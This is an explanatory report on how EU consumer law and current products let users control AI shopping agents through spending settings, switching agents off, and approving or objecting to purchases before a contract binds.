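# User Control over AI Agents That Buy on Their Behalf: Settings, Switching Off and Stopping a Purchase

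## How an AI agent comes to bind its user to a contract

An AI shopping agent is software that handles some or all of the steps of buying something for a person: finding the goods, comparing offers, accepting the seller's terms and paying. European legal texts call this software a "digital assistant". *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (European Law Institute, 2023) defines it as an algorithmic system that analyses data and takes pre-defined steps towards negotiating, concluding or performing a contract. The Institute is an independent non-profit body that drafts proposals for European law.

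An AI agent can choose a seller and agree to a contract on its user's behalf, and the user may learn of the purchase only when the parcel or the bill arrives. In older forms of automatic buying, such as direct debits, subscriptions and contracts that renew unless the customer cancels, a person chooses the seller and agrees to the contract at the start. Lawyers, banks and the companies that build agents disagree about how much control users should keep and how they should exercise it.

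The running example is a household whose agent has three errands. It orders groceries every week, for up to €150. It books a non-refundable flight for a family visit, for up to €400. And it starts a free trial of a streaming service, which becomes a paid monthly subscription unless someone cancels in time. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse can already order groceries online. A bad grocery order costs little, but the agent places 52 orders a year. A bad flight booking costs the whole fare at once. The trial costs nothing at first, but the monthly charges add up if nobody cancels.

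### One purchase, step by step

In the flight example, the user first gives the agent the route, the dates and the €400 ceiling. The agent also relies on permissions the user may have given weeks earlier, such as a saved card or a link to a shop account. Meta's Muse has separate permissions for connecting a retailer, letting the agent read an inbox and authorising a purchase, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains. At this stage the user can change anything free of charge.

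The agent then searches, often unattended. A Muse user, for example, can close the app while the agent keeps comparing offers. What the agent finds depends on which sellers admit it. Amazon blocks outside agents while it builds its own, whereas the shopping channel QVC lets them complete purchases, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The best offer may therefore be from a seller that blocks the agent. The user can still call off the search, but has little reason to, since there is no specific purchase to object to yet.

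The agent next selects a product, and if it has misunderstood the user, it may select the wrong one. In autumn 2026 the payment network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that fitted the shopper's needs, as Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with games. Since the 57% includes suggestions, the share of trips that ended in a suitable purchase may well be lower. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with a fare if it never asks the household about luggage.

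The agent then accepts the airline's terms. Until the contract binds, the user can stop the purchase and owe the airline nothing. Afterwards, the user can undo the contract only if the airline agrees or the law gives them a right to do so. For a non-refundable ticket, an alert therefore has to arrive before acceptance to help the user save the fare. Each country's own law determines exactly when the contract binds because, as the European Law Institute points out, EU consumer law does not regulate how parties conclude a contract.

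ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, illustrates how the payment works. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan, which creates a record of what they authorised. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so that neither the agent nor the seller receives the real card details. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes this sequence. The approval screen is the user's last chance to stop the purchase for free.

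The last step is delivery. Wallet users deal directly with the seller, who remains responsible for delivery, returns and customer service. EU law also gives consumers the right to withdraw from many distance contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, though there are exceptions. The streaming trial is different because its delivery has no natural end, and the household's last day to cancel for free may fall weeks after anyone last thought about the agent.

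### Two contracts and the rule of attribution

Booking the flight involves two separate contracts, which the European Law Institute labels Contract 1 and Contract 2. Contract 1 is the supply contract between the user and the supplier, the business that provides the agent. The household concludes it when it signs up for the agent. Contract 2 is the purchase contract between the user and the trader, the business that sells the goods or services. The household concludes it with the airline when the agent books the seat, and neither the agent nor its supplier is a party to it. The supplier may still earn money from the purchase. Meta, for example, gives Muse away and hopes to recover the cost from transaction fees at online checkouts, as Landymore (2026) notes in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*.

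The household is bound by a contract it never read because of attribution, the legal rule that treats an agent's actions as its user's. The European Law Institute's 2023 position applies this rule to everything an agent does, so if the agent books the wrong weekend, the airline can hold the household to the ticket. The error counts as a defect in what the agent's supplier provided, and the household can seek redress from that supplier under the supply contract. National rules on mistake may still free the household from the ticket, and the Institute's later Model Rules limit attribution where an agent departs from reasonable expectations, according to the Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025).

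A narrower account starts from the law of agency, the ordinary rules about people who act for others. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, argues that a purchase binds the user only if the agent stays within its mandate, the authority the user gave it. If the household capped the fare at €400 and the agent pays €550, the household can generally refuse the contract unless the airline had good grounds to think the agent could spend that much, which lawyers call apparent authority.

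The two accounts give the same answer when the agent keeps to its limits but differ when it exceeds them. Much then depends on whether the airline could have known about the limit. The airline sees a customer and a valid card, but cannot see a ceiling that exists only inside the agent's app. Rida suggests the EU's digital identity wallet as a remedy, because it could carry a statement that a seller can verify online, for instance that an agent may spend up to €100 for a named person. In the United States, several large banks warn that a user may have to pay the charge when an agent they authorised misunderstands, as KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports.

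Under attribution, a person is responsible for choices that software made. The European Law Institute thinks this is fair only if the user keeps enough control over the agent. This report covers three means of control, which are changing the agent's settings, switching it off and stopping a purchase.

- Parameters are the settings that govern the agent's choices, such as the €400 ceiling, a list of permitted shops or the weight that price carries against brand. The supplier or the trader may fix some of them in advance, and the user may be unable to change these pre-set parameters.
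- Deactivation means suspending the agent or switching it off for good. It acts on the agent and not on the contracts that the agent has already concluded. The streaming subscription is a contract between the household and the streaming service, so deleting the app does not in itself cancel it.
- An alert before the contract binds tells the user what the agent is about to buy. Under a confirmation model the agent buys only if the user says yes. Under an objection model it buys unless the user says no within a set time, the objection window.

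The choice between the two kinds of alert matters most when nobody answers. If a message about a €385 flight reaches the household's phone while everyone is asleep, the agent doesn't buy the ticket under the confirmation model, and the fare may have risen by the time they wake up. Under the objection model, the agent goes ahead and buys it, though it may be for the wrong weekend.

### Kinds of agent, and what they can buy in late 2026

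How much these controls matter depends on how much the agent does by itself. In the simplest arrangement that Rida describes, the agent fills a basket and the user must explicitly approve the purchase, as in ordinary online shopping. An agent with a little more freedom handles routine, low-stakes jobs, such as renewing a subscription, within a spending cap or a list of approved services. At the next level, the agent books, buys and sometimes signs under a delegation that outsiders can verify. The most autonomous agents handle the whole process, from comparing offers to paying and forwarding the invoice. One household may want several of these arrangements at once. For example, it might let the agent buy milk freely but want to approve a flight before the agent books it.

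It also matters who provides the agent. Some agents are independent applications that search many shops, some belong to a shopping platform and buy only from the traders on it, and some are built into a product. The European Law Institute gives the example of a coffee machine that counts the pods its owner has used and orders more from a trader connected with the manufacturer. A more advanced version would adjust the order according to which varieties run out fastest. The owner may have no choice of shop and may not think of the machine as an agent. A purchase can also pass from one kind of agent to another. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Google's assistant Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

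Two of the best-known new agents ask the user before they pay. OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The wallet is open at first only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Wahba describes the wallet as paying within limits that the customer sets, which fits these plans better than the present product. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in September 2026 and brought it to the UK in November. Muse also requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method, as GeekRadar notes. Under a deal between Meta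 and Shopify, Muse users are to be able to pay at stores across Shopify's platform, according to Albu (2026) in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*.

Other tools buy without asking again once the user has set a condition. Reporters at KSL, a Utah news outlet, tested an Amazon tool that tracks a product's price and buys the product when the price falls low enough. Chen (2026) reports in *Google Buy for Me Lets Gemini Auto-Purchase* that Google's "Buy for Me" completes a purchase automatically once the user's price and brand conditions are met, and that it has been rolling out to US users since November 2025. These tools handle a narrow task, buying one product at a target price, which is much easier to specify than a week's groceries.

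So far, few people buy through AI agents. Landymore, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. Over the same shopping days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much. Stripe is only one processor, and its head of economic research called agent buying a three-month-old technology. Distrust is also common. Wahba reports that 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, although 54% have used AI for at least one shopping task.

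### Four views of how much control the user should keep

On the most cautious view, an agent should make each purchase only after its user has approved that purchase. If the user does not answer a request to approve a flight, for example, the agent does not book it. Supporters accept that the user may miss the fare, because they want the user's consent to be real.

Others would let the agent go ahead but give the user a legal right to object before the contract binds, to adjust the agent's settings and to switch it off. This keeps most of the convenience of automation if users see the alert in time and know how to respond.

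A third group would have the user set limits in advance, such as a spending cap or a list of permitted shops, and record them in a mandate that a bank or a trader can check. The agent could then buy within those limits without further permission, and any payment that breaks them should fail.

Some lawyers doubt that a busy household can supervise its agent well by any of these means, and would hold the supplier responsible for purchases the user did not want. They reason that the supplier designs the agent and can prevent its mistakes more easily than users can.

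## The view that users should approve every purchase

Under the confirmation model, the agent does the work up to payment and then waits for approval. In the flight example, it finds the fare, fills in the passengers' names and shows the household what it is about to buy.

### The case for asking first

The case for approving every purchase rests mainly on consent. A household that asks for a flight under €400 has agreed only to a description, which dozens of tickets might fit, including one that departs at 5 a.m. or doesn't include luggage. An approval screen lets it agree to a particular ticket at a particular price. Holding people to contracts that software made for them, known as attribution, is easier to defend when they have seen what they are agreeing to.

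The model also protects people who don't answer, because the agent can't spend their money without approval. They may still lose out if a fare rises overnight above the household's €400 ceiling. Occasionally a missed request is more dangerous than an unwanted purchase, as when a driver doesn't answer a request to renew car insurance and ends up uninsured. But a missed purchase is usually easier to fix than an unwanted non-refundable ticket, because people can still buy the item the next day.

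Approval also gives a person the chance to catch an agent's mistake before the payment goes through. The agent may have misread its instructions, or a fraudulent website may have deceived it. How much the person catches depends on what the screen shows. A household that sees the travel dates can spot the wrong weekend. In Visa's shopping test, however, some agents never asked whether the television had to work with games, and most shoppers would not have noticed that omission from a model number and a price. A fake shop is even harder to catch, because the user has to see the seller's name and realise that something is wrong with it.

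### Who wants approval, and who wants something else

The clearest demand for user approval is in *A Digital Market That Works for Consumers* (2025), a paper by the Portuguese consumer organisation DECO on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act. The paper calls for explicit consent mechanisms so that no contract arises without "active and informed participation by the consumer". DECO complains that people often don't realise they have made a contract, or that default settings nudged them into it. It also wants a right to human review of contracts that consumers make with AI systems, and limits on automated contracting in sensitive areas such as housing, energy and insurance.

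The paper leaves open whether the consumer must take part in each purchase. A household that carefully sets up a weekly grocery order has arguably participated actively, though it can't be informed about prices the shop has not yet set.

DECO is more specific about free trials. It would forbid traders to ask for payment details when a trial begins and require them to get explicit consent before the trial becomes a paid subscription. This would close a gap in the confirmation model. If the household's agent asks for approval on the first day of the streaming trial, the screen shows a total of €0, and that one approval also covers every monthly charge that follows. Under DECO's rule, the streaming service would need a second approval before the first payment.

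Banks also worry about unwanted purchases but propose different remedies. On 22 September 2026, six of them (NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB) published principles for shopping by AI agents. They warned that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks said customers fear that an agent will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to fraud, and don't know whom to turn to if it does. They also warned that agents might ask for card details and type them directly into websites, or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

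None of the proposals in that account would require a user to approve each purchase. The banks want businesses to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction, be more open about how agents make decisions and protect customer data. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer granted and what happened before and after payment. Such a record would be at least as useful for an agent that buys within limits without asking as for one that seeks approval each time. The banks may also have limited power to set the terms, since Pizzolato's *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (2026) notes that fintech and payment companies were already moving ahead when the principles appeared.

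The card networks treat user approval as a temporary stage. Visa expects people to need reliable "human-in-the-loop" shopping, in which a person takes part in the decision, before they accept fully autonomous buying. Mastercard's *Encoding trust & control in the agentic world* reports that only one in ten consumers is willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. This is good evidence of what people want now, when few have bought anything through an agent, but weaker evidence of what they will want after a year of approving an agent's grocery orders.

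The European Commission has been more cautious than DECO. Its Digital Fairness Fitness Check, a review of EU consumer law, noted that automation gives users fewer chances to intervene and could lead to more unintended purchases. In a survey it cites, 15% of consumers said they often ended up with purchases or obligations they had not intended, even in ordinary shopping. *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, summarises the review's ideas for reform, including disclosure of how an assistant selects goods, a right for consumers to use an assistant, and rules against businesses that force automated contracting on their customers. It does not list a duty to obtain approval for each purchase.

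### The order button and the Dash button

EU law already requires something close to confirmation when a person shops online. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, the trader must show the main features of the goods and the total price directly before the consumer orders. The order button must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear, so that consumers realise they will have to pay. If the button lacks such wording, the contract does not bind the consumer.

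German courts have applied these rules to Amazon's Dash button, a small wireless device without a screen that made ordering almost automatic. A customer linked it to one product, such as a brand of detergent, and pressed it whenever the product ran low. According to Freshfields, the courts found that the button did not properly inform consumers about the goods and the price.

A Dash customer knew more than the user of an AI agent often does, having picked the product in advance and pressed a button to place each order. An agent that orders the week's groceries may choose the products itself, at prices the household has never seen, without anyone pressing a button. If the Dash customer knew too little, the household probably does too, unless the agent shows it the basket and the total before ordering.

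An agent could satisfy the wording of the rule without the household learning anything. It could read the price on the shop's website and click the correctly labelled button, and the law of attribution could treat both acts as the household's own. On the other hand, the Dash rulings concerned a gadget that the trader had designed and handed out. A shop that sells to someone else's agent does not control what the agent shows its user, and may not know that an agent is placing the order. A court could reasonably hesitate to hold the shop responsible for what the agent displays.

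Freshfields rejects the analogy with the order button. It considers the button irrelevant to automated contracts and argues that traders that allow them should not have to provide one. The firm also sees some need for exemptions, so that consumers are free to choose automation. It is right about the button, since a label on a web page is no use as a warning if no human is looking at the page. But the household still needs to know that it is about to owe money, and it could be notified by phone. Freshfields concedes that the duty to inform consumers about the goods and the price raises difficulties for automated contracts. DECO opposes simplifying the rules at this point because it considers the law on automated contracts not yet coherent enough to simplify.

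Some traders may also want users to confirm purchases. The Fitness Check points out that automated contracting increases the risk of contracts that the user's consent does not cover, and the user might then challenge them. To avoid such disputes, a trader could turn agents away or insist on the user's explicit consent.

### How current agents ask

OpenAI requires ChatGPT Wallet's security check for every purchase, whatever the price, so users cannot currently turn it off. The approval screen lists the items and the total, which covers much of what the Dash button left out. However, Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control.

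The record of an approval can count against the user. Newsroom America notes that wallet customers keep their card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as when an item arrives defective. But a ticket for the wrong weekend is not defective, and if the household approved it with a fingerprint, the airline and the bank have good evidence that the household agreed to exactly that ticket. The wallet's payment tokens address a different risk that the banks raised, which is that agents type card details into websites.

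Muse requires users to approve each purchase separately, and this has not deterred people from using it. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta told investors shopping was the most common use of Muse so far and that purchases averaged over $200. Ten million people in the United States downloaded the app in 40 days. These figures can't show whether users would buy more if they didn't have to approve each purchase.

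With Google's "Buy for Me" and Amazon's price tracker, users give approval earlier, when they set the conditions. Approving one named product at a maximum price gives them most of what an approval screen would, except the chance to reconsider just before the purchase.

### What happened to Instant Checkout

The wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at purchases inside ChatGPT. The first, Instant Checkout, launched on 29 September 2025 with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow, as Fortune (2025) reported. It also left the final decision to the user, who confirmed the order, delivery and payment without leaving the chat, according to ForkLog's *OpenAI Abandons Instant Checkout Feature in ChatGPT*.

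By March 2026 OpenAI had dropped ChatGPT's Instant Checkout feature. In a blog post that MediaPost quotes, the company said the initial version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would focus on helping people find products. Few merchants had joined. Shopify's president said on 3 March that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*.

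Sales were also weak. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout since November 2025. Albu reports in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (2026) that shoppers using Instant Checkout completed a purchase only about a third as often as those who clicked through to Walmart's website. A senior Walmart official called the experience unsatisfying.

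Customers on Walmart's website also have to confirm their orders, and they bought far more often, so the Walmart figures don't show that shoppers dislike confirming purchases. Part of the gap may arise because people who click through to a shop are more ready to buy. Eight months later, OpenAI kept the approval step but changed the payment method so that agents can pay through the systems businesses already use.

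### Approving everything, or only what matters

The main objection is that approving every purchase removes much of the benefit of having an agent. The grocery agent would ask 52 times a year, which takes more than four hours if someone needs five minutes to check each basket properly. A person who sees the same screen every week may also start tapping yes without reading it, in which case the household is interrupted every week for little protection.

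Supporters can reply that the agent needs to ask only about purchases that are expensive or hard to undo. The household would let it order up to €150 of groceries without asking, but would have to approve the flight. Price alone is a poor test, since the streaming trial is free at first. A better rule would also depend on whether the household can return the goods, whether the seller will charge again and whether the household has bought from that seller before.

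This compromise gives up some protection, because users are charged for mistakes below the threshold before anyone has seen them. An agent that adds €20 of unwanted food to every weekly order wastes €1,040 a year, more than two and a half times the ceiling for the flight, without ever needing approval. A fraudster who can guess the threshold can keep purchases below it.

It also moves the confirmation model closer to a system of limits. OpenAI's plans for spending caps, categories and time periods would do the same. The more purchases a household allows under such limits, the more its protection depends on having set them well. The two approaches still differ on purchases the household did not foresee. An agent built on the confirmation model asks about them and doesn't buy if nobody answers.

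## The view that users need a legal right to object, adjust and switch off

An agent that must ask before every purchase saves its user less work than one that can buy without asking. The European Law Institute would let agents buy without asking, provided the law gives users the right to object, adjust the agent and switch it off. It proposed this in a 2023 interim report on EU consumer law and followed it with model rules in 2025, but neither text is binding.

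### Control as a condition of being bound

The argument starts from attribution, which means treating an agent's purchases as binding on its user. The European Law Institute considers this fair only if users can approve or object to a contract beforehand, set and review the agent's parameters, and suspend or disconnect the agent.

The Institute wants the law to require suppliers to include all three controls in every agent they offer to consumers, similar to product safety rules. It calls this approach "consumer control by design". A supplier could not lawfully provide an agent without an off switch, so users would not have to negotiate for one.

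If a supplier left out a control, that would be strong evidence that the agent does not conform to the supply contract. The user could then demand a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. The Institute also thinks that if users can't set the agent's criteria or don't know what they are, the supplier could be liable for the resulting losses.

Under the remedy the Institute describes, a household without the controls can claim against the supplier, but the airline can still demand payment for the ticket. This seems inconsistent with the argument that it is fair to bind a household only when it has the controls. There is a practical reason to let the airline demand payment, since it can't tell whether a customer's agent has an off switch. Even so, the household has to pay first and then pursue the supplier, which the Institute concedes consumers might find difficult.

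### Objecting instead of approving

The Institute would accept either approval or objection, but it prefers a right to object because people use agents to automate their shopping. It suggests a phone notification shortly before the agent concludes a contract, then a brief window for the user to stop it. In the flight example, the agent would find the €385 fare, alert the household and wait until the window closed before accepting the airline's terms.

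During that time the household owes nothing, but the airline has usually promised nothing either, and may raise the fare or sell the seat to someone else. A longer window protects the household better but makes the agent worse at catching cheap fares. The Institute does not specify a length. A whole evening might suit the weekly groceries, while half an hour might be too long for the last seats on a popular flight.

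The Institute says explicitly that a purchase remains binding if the user fails to stop it. The right to object therefore protects only users who are paying attention, and failing to object counts against everyone else. The Institute bases its preference on the purpose of automation, but offers no evidence about how many people would notice an alert or react in time. It also acknowledged in 2023 that it lacked robust data on what agents companies might sell and whether consumers would want them.

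The Institute suggests that the alert announcing a purchase could also include the information that EU law requires traders to give before a contract. The agent could also indicate whether it is about to accept the trader's standard terms. This would address part of the problem that German courts found with Amazon's Dash button. But the law only requires traders to provide the information, and a user who ignores the alert won't read it.

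Objections could also improve the agent's later choices. The Institute expects designers to make agents learn from the purchases that users stop. In its example, a consumer buys presents for friends, and the agent mistakes these for the consumer's own tastes and starts buying similar things. If the consumer doesn't stop those purchases, they may further distort the agent's picture of the consumer. A user who ignores the alerts could therefore end up with unwanted goods and an agent that gets worse over time.

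The objection model also depends on whether the EU's order-button rule allows an agent to acknowledge the obligation to pay or requires a human to confirm. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück who helped to draft the Institute's model rules, considers this unclear in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026). If a court required a human to confirm, silence during an objection window would not be enough, and the contract might not bind the consumer. Busch suggests that the law may need to make clear that an agent's acknowledgement is enough.

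### Why not a right to withdraw afterwards

The Institute also considered a grace period for users to withdraw from a contract after their agent had concluded it. This would help people who miss the alert and learn of the purchase from a confirmation email or a parcel. The Institute prefers a right to object beforehand, because consumers already have a right of withdrawal for many online contracts and a grace period would often overlap with it. Where EU law excludes a type of contract from that right, the Institute would rather review the exclusion than create a special rule for agents.

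The protections overlap for a television or a pair of shoes, but much less for what the household in the running example buys. EU law gives consumers no general right to withdraw from a contract for a plane ticket or for food that spoils quickly. A grace period would therefore add protection for the flight and much of the weekly shop.

It would also move the cost of the agent's mistakes to the trader. An airline that had to refund a ticket days later might be unable to resell the seat, and would have a good reason to turn agents away. The Institute suggests considering a narrower exclusion for everyone, but this could cost the airline even more, because travellers who booked for themselves would gain the same right. An objection before the contract binds costs the airline little, which is a stronger reason for the Institute's preference than the overlap.

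The existing right of withdrawal should at least work for people who use agents. New EU rules require traders to offer a withdrawal button or similar function on the websites and apps where they conclude contracts. The Institute wants traders to design the function so that agents can use it too. Busch points out that some agents will never see the button because they communicate with shops directly through shared technical standards such as the Universal Commerce Protocol. He raises the idea of a "withdrawal API", a command that software could send instead of clicking the button. Otherwise, a household might tell its agent to cancel a television order and find that the agent can't.

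### Adjusting and disconnecting the agent

The Institute's parameters include the maximum value of a contract, how often the agent may buy and which traders it may use. The household would use them to set its €150 grocery limit and weekly schedule. The Institute expects suppliers of independent apps to offer such settings anyway.

A trader that supplies its own agent has less reason to let users change its settings. A company that makes coffee machines and also earns money from pods gains nothing by letting owners add a cheaper shop. For such agents, the Institute may want the law to state expressly that users can choose the parameters, and it takes the Digital Services Act's rules on recommendation systems as a model. Users could not change everything, and the company could still tie the machine to one shop if it clearly told the owner.

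The right to disconnect follows from the idea that nobody should have to keep using an agent, so users should be able to pause it or switch it off. The Institute leaves the precise scope of this right open because it may depend on how suppliers make money, particularly when the agent is part of a physical product. For example, a company might sell its coffee machine cheaply and rely on automatic pod orders for its profit. If owners can switch off automatic ordering on the first day, the company may have to charge more for the machine.

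The right to disconnect could also make it harder for buyers to return a product with a faulty agent. EU sales law treats software as part of a product if the product could not perform its functions without it. A coffee machine still makes coffee when its ordering agent is off, so the agent may not count as part of the machine. If the agent is faulty, the owner could then have a claim over the software but might be unable to return the machine. The Institute therefore proposes that the law treat any product with a pre-installed agent as including that agent.

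### What the Model Rules require

The European Law Institute developed its proposals between March 2022 and February 2025. Its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* lists the European Commission, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the retail association EuroCommerce among the project's observers. The Institute's fellows adopted the Model Rules on 15 April 2025, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (European Law Institute, 2025). The rules have 25 articles in five chapters, which cover general principles, the design of agents, supply contracts, purchase contracts and suppliers' liability to third parties. The obligations on businesses vary with the size of the business.

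Article 6 sets the rule for stopping a purchase. Marie Jull Sørensen, a law professor at Aalborg University and one of the drafters, explained it at a webinar in June 2025. According to the European Law Institute's summary of her talk, suppliers must build in a confirmation model or an objection model, "or allow consumers to opt out entirely". A choice between the two models has replaced the earlier preference for objection.

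The summary does not specify what consumers can opt out of. Users might be able to turn off the alerts, in which case the household could let its agent buy groceries without any message, relying only on the €150 limit. Or they might be able to turn off automatic buying, so that the agent only searches and recommends. A supplier that offered this choice might not have to send alerts to users who left automatic buying on.

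The first reading fits better with the Institute's earlier argument, which treats switching off the agent as a separate control. It would also suit a household that trusts its agent to buy milk but not flights. On either reading, however, an agent could conclude a contract without giving the user a chance to stop that purchase. This would be less protection than the interim report proposed, which was to make the chance to approve or object a feature of every agent. If users could opt out of alerts, the design of the sign-up screen would also matter, because a supplier could encourage new users to turn them off before they had seen the agent make a mistake.

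Other articles concern problems that a user could not easily spot in an alert. Busch notes that Article 12 requires suppliers to disclose possible conflicts of interest. A household might look more closely at a recommended fare if it knew that the supplier earned a commission from the airline. In 2023 the Institute considered a stricter rule under which an agent could serve either the consumer or the trader, but not both. It feared that this could prevent shopping platforms and manufacturers from offering agents.

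Article 15 requires a supplier to warn users once it learns that a trading partner is problematic. This could help with fake shops, because the supplier may hear of a fraud from many other customers before it reaches this household. But it does little for the first victims, because the duty begins only when the supplier knows of the problem. Article 22 adds a safeguard by limiting attribution when an agent departs from reasonable expectations.

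In his 2026 paper, Busch goes further and raises the possibility of mandatory "circuit-breakers" for agents that buy without asking. These would require a human to confirm purchases above a certain value or in certain categories. The household could then use the objection model for groceries but would still have to approve the flight. Busch also favours different rules for different kinds of agent. He sees a greater risk in an agent built into a phone's operating system, which could become the main way the phone's owner buys anything, than in an independent app that the owner can replace more easily.

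The Model Rules may also have some influence outside the EU. Twigg-Flesner (2025), in *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law*, argues that they provide a template for developing consumer law in the United Kingdom. Like Busch, he helped to draft them.

### The objection that the rules are too rigid

Dirk Staudenmayer, who heads a unit in the European Commission's justice department, praised the Model Rules' contribution to legal certainty at the June 2025 webinar, but warned that some provisions might hold back innovation by imposing overly rigid obligations. The Institute's summary does not identify those provisions. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. She also asked whether the rules are fair to traders when an agent behaves unpredictably.

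According to the Institute, Sørensen replied briefly, emphasising transparency, accountability and strong consumer safeguards, and was open to using the rules as a basis for model contract terms. This is at most a partial answer. Contract terms can be easier to adapt than legislation, but they don't help a user whose supplier leaves them out.

The Institute has itself warned against rigid rules. In 2023 it examined a new EU right to human intervention for people who buy financial services through a trader's online tools. It thought the right could make market entry harder for start-ups and suggested limiting the right to contracts above a certain value. A similar threshold could make the three controls less burdensome, but it would have the same weaknesses as a price threshold for approvals.

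Whether Article 6 would hold back innovation depends on the product. ChatGPT Wallet and Meta's Muse already ask for approval before each purchase, so they appear to meet the requirement for a confirmation model. Google's "Buy for Me" is harder to classify because it buys once the user's conditions are met, without asking again. A pause for objections could make it miss a short-lived discount. Google could argue that users already confirmed the purchase by setting the conditions, or rely on the opt-out if that covers alerts. A rule that left it unclear whether such tools comply could discourage them even if it did not forbid them.

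Busch answers the worry about innovation more fully. He accepts that lawmakers who act early may regulate a technology whose future they can't foresee, but thinks the risk of acting too late is now greater. Without clear rules, cautious companies might not offer agents in the EU at all, while others might ignore the uncertainty and leave their users with less protection than people who shop for themselves. He cites online platforms, which the EU regulated only once doing so had become difficult and costly. Busch's paper represents only his own views, but he wrote it for a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

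His argument is stronger for some rules than for others. Companies and consumers both need to know whether a contract made by an agent is valid, and a clear rule would make agents easier to sell. An objection window benefits companies less and can slow a purchase down, so the case for making the window compulsory depends mainly on how many unwanted purchases it would prevent.

### Turning the rules into contract terms

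The Institute's next project is a set of model contract terms, which businesses could use without waiting for legislation. It is working with UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. In 2024 UNCITRAL adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can enact to recognise contracts made by software and settle who is bound by them. The model law does not include ready-made contract clauses.

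According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, the new project would write such clauses for supply contracts and for purchases made through agents. The clauses could take the form of a framework agreement between the parties or a platform's terms and conditions. The project covers contracts between businesses as well as consumer contracts. Tang, who had criticised the Model Rules, sits on its advisory committee. The Institute has moved the planned finish from November 2026 to March 2027.

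A clause on objection could specify how long the user has to object and what happens if the alert never reaches the user's phone. The Institute has not yet settled the terms, and businesses would be free to leave them out. A supplier that earns money from every purchase may not want a clause that makes purchases easier to stop. The terms could still serve as a benchmark, which is one of the Institute's aims. A consumer organisation could compare a supplier's contract with the model terms and point out that the right to suspend the agent was missing.

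The European Commission has its own expert group on AI contracting, which is also helping to prepare model terms. Busch, a member of the group, expects the terms to draw on UNCITRAL's model law. The two sets of terms may well be similar because the groups of experts overlap, but they could confuse businesses if they set different rules for the same alert.

### What the European Commission has proposed

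Two ideas in the Commission's 2024 Fitness Check, a right to use agents and rules against forcing automated contracts on consumers, resemble suggestions the Institute made in 2023. The Institute drafted an article to create the right, and it wanted the law to presume that a contract term is unfair if it requires consumers to use an agent. These ideas mainly protect a person's choice of whether to use an agent, and do much less to help a household whose agent is about to book the wrong flight.

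On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) and a companion directive. The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The Commission lists new rules on dark patterns (designs that manipulate users), influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, practices that maximise spending, addictive design, price marketing and fairness in contracts.

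The Commission's list of aims for the Act does not mention AI agents or a right to object to an agent's purchase, adjust its parameters or switch it off. "Fairness in contracts" is a broad heading, and the package also includes general measures that could affect agents, but this is far from the explicit duty on suppliers that the Institute proposed.

The companion directive would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, to which the Institute had suggested adding a chapter on contracts made through agents. The Commission says the new directive is meant to simplify the rules, reducing the administrative burden on traders while maintaining consumer protection. DECO had opposed simplification at this stage.

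Busch had wanted more from the package. In July 2026 he called the Act a good opportunity to ensure that consumers keep control when agents buy for them. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* summarises an earlier proposal in which he asked for the Act to cover agents explicitly, with built-in consent signals and a human override. The override would be similar to the Institute's rights to object and disconnect.

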